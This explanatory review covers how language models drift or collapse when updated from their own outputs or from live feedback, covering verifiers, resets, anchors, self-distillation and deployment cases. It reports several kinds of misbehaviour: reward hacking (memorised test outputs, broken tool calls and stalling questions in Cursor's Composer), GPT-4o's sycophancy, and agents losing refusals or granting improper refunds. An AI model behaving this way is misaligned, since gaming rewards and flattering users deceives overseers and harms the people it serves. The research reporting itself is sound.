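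It isn't clear that the agents learned much from the updates Settlement kept. Over all 274 ALFWorld tasks, they succeeded 83–84% of the time with Settlement and 82.1% with the original weights, which is not a reliable difference. Each decision depended on 20 validation tasks, which is too few to detect a small improvement, though the check is much better at catching a disaster. If two models each have an 85% chance of completing any task and their attempts are independent, the first will beat the second on 20 tasks about 41% of the time by luck. Settlement kept 19–33% of the batches, so many of those could have passed by chance.

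It also takes a lot of extra compute. Before each decision, the current and changed models each attempt the 20 validation tasks. With 12 decisions per run, that makes 480 extra attempts for 274 actual tasks.

### Tasks without a reliable check

Many tasks have no tool that can check answers the way a Python interpreter or a logic solver can. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most in math and logic and less on questions about facts or specialist science, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. A search engine or database could supply missing facts, but the check would then depend on the quality of those sources.

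Settlement can use any human text as a check, but predicting a novel better doesn't show that a model gives better advice. Settlement's agent version needs tasks that can fail safely, such as those in a simulated kitchen that can be reset after a failed attempt. Mistakes with a real customer's order often can't be undone.

Even a check that takes little compute may have errors that a model can learn to exploit. If the errors are random, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, right answers still get 0.8 more reward on average, so training continues in the right direction with a weaker signal. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding up to 15% noise lowered accuracy by less than two points.

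Predictable errors are more dangerous because the model can learn to exploit them. Suppose a coding test always uses the same three inputs. A program that memorizes the three outputs gets the same full reward as one that solves the problem, and it may be easier to write. If the model finds this shortcut, the test rewards it every time. In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that such systematic errors could slow training, stop its progress or make the model collapse, depending on which outputs the verifier misjudged.

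A verifier's average accuracy before training isn't enough to show that it is safe to train on. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that training plateaus or collapses when a model can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts, while random verifier errors mostly delay learning. Random errors can still lower the final result when training time is limited.

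By this standard, the tool-verified vote has a weakness, because the verifier reads the solution it checks. Persuasive wording in a solution could lead the verifier to copy a mistake, and the smallest verifier often copied mistakes even without such wording. Hiding the solution would prevent this but would also remove a useful hint about how to solve the problem. User approval in a live product can be exploited in a similar way, since a model can learn to write answers that people accept without checking.

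## Do short runs, resets and anchors work as they do for classifiers?

When no reliable check exists, developers can still limit how far a model drifts. With classifiers, periodic resets and frozen teachers worked best, while penalties for changing the weights were unreliable. Most of this holds for language models, but they can lose more of what they have learned in a reset than classifiers do, and a frozen teacher isn't always the best choice. Language models can also train for a long time without collapsing if the set of problems is very small, a case the classifier studies didn't test.

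### Few problems, many passes

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on random subsets of the DAPO math problems. Every run took 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the runs differed only in how many distinct problems they used.

| Different problems | Passes in 600 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Reward hacking |
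| 2,048 | 9 | Reward hacking |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward hacking |

Across three random seeds, the runs on 32 problems never collapsed and the runs on 512 always did. A long run is therefore not enough to cause collapse. Single passes through four math datasets showed clear reward hacking on the sets of about 40,000 and 56,000 problems but not on those of 8,000 and 17,000. This comparison is weaker evidence because the larger sets also took more steps.

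One likely reason is that a small set runs out of training signal. Under GRPO, a problem has no effect on the weights once all its samples agree, and on 32 problems the majority-vote reward quickly approached 1. A large set continues to include problems on which the model's samples still disagree, and each update on them changes weights that all problems share. He and colleagues suggest that the model overfits a small set without changing its general behavior much. Ding's theory also predicts that a model starts giving every problem the same answer only when the set is large enough.

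The same might be true of a classifier that trains repeatedly on 32 images, since entropy training also stops changing the model once it is certain. But repetition alone doesn't prevent collapse. Sójka and colleagues saw classifiers collapse on repeated images, although a single pass through CIFAR-10-C has about 150,000 images, far more than 32.

The model improved on AIME 2024 and AMC even in the small run described earlier, where most of the majority answers to the 32 training problems were wrong. Correct labels can't explain much of that gain, because only one or two majority answers were right, and only at a few early steps. The model may have learned to format its answers as expected, or the sharpening may have carried over to problems where its leading answer was right. On the 32 training problems, however, it settled firmly on wrong answers.

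### Training on the test questions

On this evidence, adapting to one small benchmark looks fairly safe. When He and colleagues trained the same model on the 40 problems of AMC, its accuracy on AMC rose and then leveled off, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. Training on DAPO with the same number of problems per step led to the usual rise and fall in accuracy.

The two Qwen2.5-Math models that scored well above their initial majority votes were trained for 100 passes on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, without the answers. They were then tested on the same questions. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

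| Model | Vote of 1,024 samples, before training | Single sample, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8 | 68.1 |

Drawing more samples before training would not have closed the gap, because the smaller model's vote was already at 38.4% with 32 samples. If the scores are right, training did more than make each model repeat its initial votes.

However, other researchers got much lower scores with the same method and models. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), the smaller model reached 16.5% on AIME 2024. Zuo et al. got the larger one to 40.2%, a gain of about three points over its initial votes, or one problem out of 30. The setups may have differed a lot. He et al. may also have labeled their table with the wrong benchmark, since their scores would be less surprising on AMC, which is easier. In tests by Lin et al. on three other models,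 TTRL raised AIME 2024 accuracy by 2 to 33 points. None of these models fell below its frozen copy, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The original TTRL runs were also short. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through AIME 2024 but only 10 through the 500 problems of MATH-500. The MATH-500 runs covered about 5,000 problems, counting repeats, while the unstable runs on 512 problems covered 19,200 at twice the peak learning rate. A developer who trains for longer on about 500 problems can't assume that the original results still apply.

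Learning from users is different because new questions keep arriving. A model that keeps its updates from one set of 30 questions to the next will soon have trained on hundreds of different problems. It would train on them one set at a time instead of mixed together, and these experiments don't show whether that is safer. Restoring the original weights between sets would remove the risk from accumulated updates.

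### What a reset costs

Luo and colleagues tested resets on their smallest model, which writes a stream of text and trains on it. Every few chunks, they restored the adapted weights to their initial values but left the recent text in the attention window.

| Reset schedule | Added loss at the end (nats) | Share of the harm remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.01 | 100% |
| Every 32 chunks | 1.92 | 63.9% |
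| Every 8 chunks | 0.17 | 5.8% |

Resetting every eight chunks removed 94.2% of the harm. But on human text, where updates are useful, the same schedule reduced the benefit of training from 0.085 to 0.0375 nats, leaving 44.1% of it.

A reset does less harm to a classifier than to a language model that trains on a stream. The classifier loses what it learned about handling a kind of corruption, but it can relearn this from the next images. The language model also loses the particular passages it stored in its weights, and it can't relearn those that have left the attention window.

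The timing of resets also matters more than it does for classifiers. Doubling the interval hardly affected the classifiers that Press and colleagues tested, but quadrupling it in Luo and colleagues' tests left eleven times as much harm. This may be because a reset repairs the weights but not the text. If the text has already degraded, the restored model continues from it and may train on more degraded text. Eight chunks are also exactly as long as the attention window, but this could be a coincidence, since Luo and colleagues tested only two schedules.

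Periodic resets made classifiers better than their frozen copies. In the self-writing model, resets only made self-training less harmful, and the model still ended 0.17 nats worse than a copy that discarded its updates from generated text. Part of that gap may come from the resets themselves, because they also erased what the model had learned from the human text at the start.

The most extreme form of resetting restores the original model after every prompt. In the method that Xu and colleagues study, each prompt gets a new set of small added matrices whose product starts at zero, so the model begins exactly as its developers released it. This keeps errors from building up across prompts, but it also discards anything useful the model learned from them.

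Taking only a few steps per prompt requires much larger steps than in normal training, which makes it harder to choose a safe step size. Xu and colleagues therefore train a small second network, on prompts with known answers, to set the step size for each layer and step. The most effective pattern they found was a large first step followed by much smaller ones. A reset schedule alone can't control step size, because it only determines how long a bad update lasts.

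### Why a weak penalty does little

An anchor keeps a model close to its starting point without fully resetting it. The usual anchor for classifiers was a penalty for changing the weights, and it gave mixed results.

The usual anchor in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty, which limits changes in the model's output probabilities rather than in its weights. In He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 barely delayed collapse and made training more erratic. When the model was rewarded for confidence, training still collapsed with the penalty for every reward except self-certainty, which was stable with or without it.

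The earlier formula for a full update helps explain why the effect was so small. Suppose the KL penalty measures the distance from the original model, and m₀ is the original probability of the majority answer. If that answer keeps winning the vote, its probability m ends up at

m / (1 − m) = e^(1/β) × m₀ / (1 − m₀)

m₀ never changes, so the odds can't keep multiplying from round to round as they did before. The table shows where an answer that starts at 0.4 would stop.

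| Penalty weight β | Final probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 |
| 0.005 | Practically 1 |

At a strength of 0.005, the penalty does almost nothing to keep the model from becoming unanimous. The numbers don't translate directly to GRPO, which rescales the rewards, but they suggest that a useful penalty would have to be far stronger than the experiment's. He et al. tried only one strength, so their result doesn't rule out strong anchors.

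A strong anchor would also limit useful learning. With β = 1, a correct answer that starts with a probability of 0.4 also stops at 0.64. The penalty applies whether or not the answer is right, so it mainly suits a developer who would accept smaller gains in return for smaller losses.

### Teachers that know more than the student

Frozen teachers protected classifiers better than moving-average ones over long streams, but like the student, they had to predict the labels. With language models, the teacher can have information the student lacks. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. As the student, it is given only the question and writes a response. The teacher is also given a demonstration, a correct solution or feedback, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at every token.

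Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, report good results with a version called SDFT, which uses expert demonstrations. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time as the student, without a demonstration, and 100% as the teacher, with one. In another experiment, one model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence, and kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary training on the demonstrations, it lost earlier skills.

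Larger models benefited more from self-distillation, unlike in the majority-vote comparisons. It was worse than ordinary training at 3 billion parameters, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion, probably because larger models learn more from a demonstration in the prompt. Some forgetting remained, and the method needs expert demonstrations, which users rarely supply.

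Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, got much worse results with a related method, SDPO. They trained a model on math, science, tool use and programming in sequence, using either SDPO or ordinary GRPO with external rewards.

With a frozen teacher, SDPO learned faster than GRPO at first. After the math stage, it scored 56.4% on competition problems, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% before training. By the end of the sequence, its math score had dropped to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. With a moving-average teacher that moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step, the model collapsed after the third task, with scores close to zero. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. A test that ended after the first task would have favored SDPO, much as short image streams favored ETA.

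The comparison with GRPO isn't entirely fair because SDPO used a learning rate ten times as high, which could account for some of its early advantage and some of its later forgetting. The results also conflict less with those for SDFT than they seem to, because Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with ordinary training on demonstrations, not with reinforcement learning. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, places the method between the two, with less forgetting than training on demonstrations and more than reinforcement learning, but lists testing this placement as an open problem.

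### Good labels can still cause drift

Wang and colleagues also explain mathematically why self-distillation can change a model more than its task requires. Suppose a model gives two correct solutions, A and B, a probability of 0.2 each, and wrong solutions share the other 0.6. The smallest change that raises its success rate to 80% gives A and B 0.4 each, with a KL divergence of 0.33 nats from the original model. A teacher that has seen solution A might instead assign 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B. The success rate is the same, but the divergence is 0.59 nats.

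The extra 0.25 nats comes from learning to prefer A over B, which doesn't affect the score. The teacher may pass on its wording or format in the same way. If a larger divergence means more forgetting, as earlier research suggests, then self-distillation can cause forgetting even when every solution given to the teacher is correct.

Undoing part of the weight change after training can recover some of the lost performance. Wang and colleagues took a model that had trained on math with a frozen teacher, halved the change in its weights and kept only the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix. Its score on logic puzzles rose from 74.5% to 79.4%, close to the original 81.6%, and it kept about three quarters of its gain on competition math. They tested this after one task and didn't report whether the same edit would prevent the losses in the four-task sequence.

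### How quickly the teacher should change

A teacher that moves 5% of the way at each step changes much faster than the moving-average teachers in classifiers, which typically move 0.1%. After 50 steps, 8% of the original model is left in it. A typical classifier teacher takes about 2,560 steps to reach 8%.

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing or partly updating the teacher every ten steps and freezing it in between. The table shows accuracy in percent after 50 steps of training on math. The average covers five benchmarks.

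| Teacher | Competition math | Graduate-level science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.7 | 62.9 | 67.4 |
| Frozen | 56.4 | 58.7 | 71.9 |
| Moves 5% at every step | 34.4 | 55.9 | 65.3 |
| Moves 40% every ten steps | 55.0 | 59.0 | 71.8 |
| Copies the student every ten steps | 57.5 | 60.9 | 72.9 |

Moving the teacher 5% of the way toward the student at every step takes it about as far as moving it 40% of the way every ten steps, yet the results are very different. This suggests that changing the teacher slightly at every step did more harm than the total distance it moved.

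The best result came from copying the student into the teacher, which completely removes the original model from the teacher. This is surprising given the classifier results, but the test lasted only 50 steps. Any mistakes in the copy become part of the next target. Wang and colleagues didn't report testing this method on the four-task sequence.

Other studies disagree about the best rate, though fast updates often do badly. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), a frozen teacher worked better than one that moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step. The moving teacher made the student more confident and its responses shorter, then took on the same traits as it was updated toward the student. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a rate of 5% caused a severe collapse in safety and general ability,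 and even 1% reduced general ability.

*It Takes Two* (2026) reports the opposite for training a model to handle private information appropriately. A frozen teacher became outdated, and a teacher update rate of 1% beat 0.1% and 0.01% on all three measures. Using the current student as its own teacher was unstable. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that a moving-average teacher worked best. A frozen teacher was stable but weaker, and a teacher identical to the current student made training diverge.

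A frozen teacher is less clearly the best choice for language models than it was for classifiers. This may be partly because a language-model teacher with a demonstration or solution in its prompt gets new information with every problem, so it can improve along with the student. A classifier's teacher can pass on only its own predictions, and updating it mostly adds the student's mistakes.

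## What has happened to language models updated in live use?

Cursor and OpenAI have both described language models that picked up unwanted behavior from live users' feedback. Neither model collapsed the way classifiers do. Each got better at what its training rewarded, but with a side effect that its developer disliked. In laboratory studies, agents that learn from experience have also become less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes with no change to their weights.

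### Learning when not to make a suggestion

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

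0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Suppose it is very confident in an edit that users accept 10% of the time. Entropy training would make it even more confident, but with this reward, showing the edit gets −0.15 on average, so training makes the model suggest it less often.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative and both models had the same number of opportunities, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions rather than more useful suggestions.

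This kind of training needs examples from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each update before it can compute the next one. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor described a similar process for Composer, the model behind its coding agent, in March 2026. In the account by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle has five steps:

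1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes live.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor also ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%.

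This differs from a classifier adapting to unlabeled images in three ways. The reward depends on what people do with the code, so a confident mistake can lose reward. The batches are also very large, which helps average out the noise in individual reactions. Suppose users keep 60% of edits and a better version would raise that to 61%. Over 1,000 edits, chance alone typically moves the share by about 1.5 points, which is more than the improvement. Over a million edits, it moves the share by about 0.05 points. Finally, Cursor tests each version before release, much as Settlement tests an update before keeping it.

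Large batches average out random errors, but they leave consistent ones in place. Training found two of these in Composer's reward.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken calls, so these calls could never receive a negative reward. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Real attempts that failed were still used in the updates, and each made a real attempt less likely. Since the probabilities of all the options sum to one, broken calls probably became more likely as a result. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

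In the other case, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward kept favoring questions over edits no matter how many the model asked. Jackson and colleagues say that the editing rate would have dropped steeply if they hadn't noticed the trend while monitoring and changed the reward.

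In both cases the model could avoid a penalty by not doing the work. Tab's reward is also zero when the model suggests nothing, but a missing suggestion does the user little harm, whereas someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug gets nothing from a broken command.

Both were cases of reward hacking. They resemble the model that answers "0" to every math problem, because in each case one easy response spread across many tasks. Users' reactions didn't prevent either case, so engineers had to notice the behavior and fix the reward.

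### What Cursor's figures leave open

The improvement in kept edits is hard to interpret because of the second exploit. If a model asks a question whenever an edit looks risky, the edits it does make will be easier, and users will keep more of them. The lower latency is also ambiguous, because a model can respond faster by doing less. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the A/B test came before or after they fixed the reward, and they give no sample size, duration or margin of error.

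The release test also doesn't establish how Composer would compare with a frozen copy after months of updates. Jackson and colleagues describe it as a check that the new version isn't worse than the previous one. Small losses can pass such a check every time and still add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 survey, gives a hypothetical example in which safety compliance falls by 1% per generation, leaving 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, after 50 generations. At one release every five hours, 50 generations would take less than eleven days. Comparing every version with the same old copy would reveal the total loss.

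A company's own test suite can also become unreliable. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses in a footnote that an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase accidentally entered the model's training data and gave it an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left the benchmark out of the published comparison and removed the data for future models. The leak affected a different model from Composer 1.5, so it isn't evidence against the earlier results, but it does show why outside tests would be valuable. Cursor also has a commercial reason to publish its successes, and it can describe only the exploits it found.

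Cursor's later announcements focus more on training before release. Cursor credits Composer 2.5 to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with code and tools. Training on old interactions lets a company test the finished model for longer, but the model no longer learns from its own latest mistakes.

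Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, has also updated a language model in live use. The model suggests searches on the home page, and part of its reward comes from a second model that predicts clicks. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily reinforcement-learning updates improved click measures in a ten-day A/B test. Ten days is short compared with the streams that exposed collapse in classifiers. The language model could also learn to suggest searches whose clicks the predictor overestimates.

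### When users like the wrong answer

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went wrong because of what users approved of. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

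A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

- honest: 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favors the flattering answer once w, the weight on the ratings, exceeds one third. If two changes each add 0.2 to w, either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead. Together they raise w to 0.4, and training starts to favor flattery even if neither reward becomes less accurate.

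OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It started the rollout on April 24 and finished it the next day. On April 27 it changed the model's instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

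This was closer to reward hacking than to the collapse of a model adapting without labels, because what users approved of differed from what was in their real interests. The ratings came from people, so the model's own mistaken predictions did not accumulate as labels. OpenAI also trained the new version before releasing it, so the model wasn't learning from conversations as they happened. The new version may even have been better than the old one by the ratings.

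Mistaken feedback is more likely to be corrected when it concerns code. A programmer who accepts a faulty edit may find the fault when the program fails and remove the edit, but someone who gives a thumbs-up to flattering advice may never find out that the advice was bad. The Cursor results are therefore weak evidence that live feedback would work as well for a general chatbot.

OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. *SAGE* (2026) describes a live product with a similar rule. In each cycle, software reads users' conversations and proposes new prompts, then spends about 48 hours testing up to three that have passed clinical review. The winner is chosen by how many users return the next day. A prompt could raise that number by making people more dependent on the product, so the clinical review has to catch harms that the test would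 reward.

### Notes that shrink

The product in *SAGE* changes its prompt but not the model's weights. Written memory works similarly, and bad notes can make a model perform worse than a copy with no notes.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which the model rewrites all its notes after each task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same model scored without notes.

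The paper calls this "context collapse". It also meets the frozen-copy definition of collapse, since the model did worse with the notes it had left than it would have with none. But the cause was a single rewrite in which the model discarded more than 99% of its notes, not gradient updates that strengthened a wrong answer. This is one case study, so it doesn't show how often such rewrites happen.

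The paper's own method, ACE, stores the notes as separate items. The model proposes new items, and ordinary software merges them into the file and removes duplicates, so no single step rewrites the whole file. On AppWorld, this raised average task success from 42.4% to 59.5%. ACE didn't need correct answers for this because the agent could see whether its code had worked.

The model received no such feedback on financial questions. The table shows its accuracy in percent when it updated its notes after each question, on two tasks: labeling terms in financial documents and making financial calculations.

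| Notes | Correct answers available? | Labeling | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Yes | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | No | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE | Yes | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE | No | 67.3 | 78.5 |

Without correct answers, the model could rely only on its own judgment of its work, and Dynamic Cheatsheet scored lower than the model without notes on both tasks. ACE scored lower than the model without notes on labeling but 11 points higher on calculation. Storing notes as separate items prevents sudden deletion, but it doesn't stop the model from writing down a mistake.

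A model can also draw its lessons from a majority vote. In *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a frozen model answers several rewordings of a question. It compares a response from the largest group of matching answers with one from the rest, then writes rules about what to do and what to avoid. In one example, Henry and three friends share some pizzas, and the model writes a rule against dividing by three instead of four. If most answers had divided by three, the model could have stored the opposite rule. The method reportedly outperforms the same model without rules, and a person can at least read and delete a bad rule.

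### Changing the prompt or changing the weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods of updating Qwen3-8B, some that change its prompt and others that change its weights. It finds that the best method depends on what has changed in the world.

In one test, the model learned tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the best-scoring versions, improved financial accuracy by almost 40% during the financial stage but had lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Self-distillation learned more slowly, but it was the only method that finished at or above the original model's score on all three tasks.

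So a model can forget without any change to its weights, because the new prompt replaces the advice that helped with the old task. This forgetting is easier to avoid in practice, because a developer who knows which task the user has can keep a separate prompt for each task, which the test didn't allow.

The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with facts that stayed the same. Scores from 0 to 1 measure how closely answers overlap with the correct ones. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation halved its score on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning with known answers did best among the methods that change weights, learning some new facts without forgetting the old ones.

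Reinforcement learning did badly in the third test, which asked whether a company's stock would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. The outcome depends heavily on chance, so the reward often reinforced poor reasoning. Self-distillation did better, and its accuracy on future years rose from around 50% to about 62%, though fewer years remained to test as training went on. A reward can therefore make a model worse even when it is based on something entirely outside the model, such as a stock price.

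This comparison uses a weaker version of self-distillation than the one Shenfeld and colleagues tested. The teacher is the model from the previous stage and isn't given a demonstration, so it provides no new information. That may explain why the method did so poorly on changed facts. All three tests also use the same fairly small model.

Developers can combine weight training with changes to a model's prompt or stored experience. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) trained a model on three tasks in sequence, with 200 reinforcement-learning steps each. On a task where training the weights alone stalled, accuracy reached 34.2% with the prompt also optimized once at the start of each task, and 40.6% with the prompt updated throughout. All the methods kept about the same accuracy on an earlier task, so the advantage came from faster learning, not less forgetting. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at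 Test Time?* (November 2026) similarly finds that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can improve how agents use their stored experience.

### Losing the habit of refusing

Better performance on the intended task can hide a loss elsewhere. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents that improve themselves become less safe. A coding agent with 480 billion parameters worked through real software problems for three rounds, saving strategies for later use while its weights stayed fixed. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this process to 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt.

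The share of requests for which the agent produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. By then, it neither refused nor successfully carried out about a quarter of requests, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in actual harm. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9%, still far below the starting rate.

Models that changed their weights also became less safe. In Absolute Zero, a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them, while a program checks its answers. Safety declined gradually over a 200-step run of this method. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) found a similar pattern in three small models trained for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and another self-training method. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests at the start and about 70–75% at the end, with most of the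 drop in the first 200 steps. A program that checks code can keep the code correct, but it can't prevent this loss because it doesn't reward refusals.

Memory can cause a more abrupt change. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when unsafe responses increased. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Each test had only ten questions, but the agent's records support this explanation. The GPT-4o problem was similar, but it involved millions of ratings instead of one.

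Even memories of harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories of ordinary web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful tasks. All seven became more likely to comply. To check whether the longer prompt caused this, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that each model carried out.

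| Model | No memories | Harmless memories | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra length made little difference, so the content of the memories must explain most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues think the memories encourage action because they are all examples of finishing a task. For example, a note on how to light a stove can become harmful when someone asks the agent to start a fire. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, and their safety didn't recover in runs of more than 800 steps.

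Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused more harmless requests. A developer who watched only the refusal rate could mistake this for a full recovery.

For models that change their weights, Liu and colleagues propose penalizing changes to the internal features that contribute most to a refusal, less than 2% of the total, while the rest of the model trains freely. This method preserved refusals better than adding a safety reward, with little loss of ability. It resembles a frozen teacher for a single behavior and has the same limit. Because the features come from the original model, it can preserve only the refusals that model already had.
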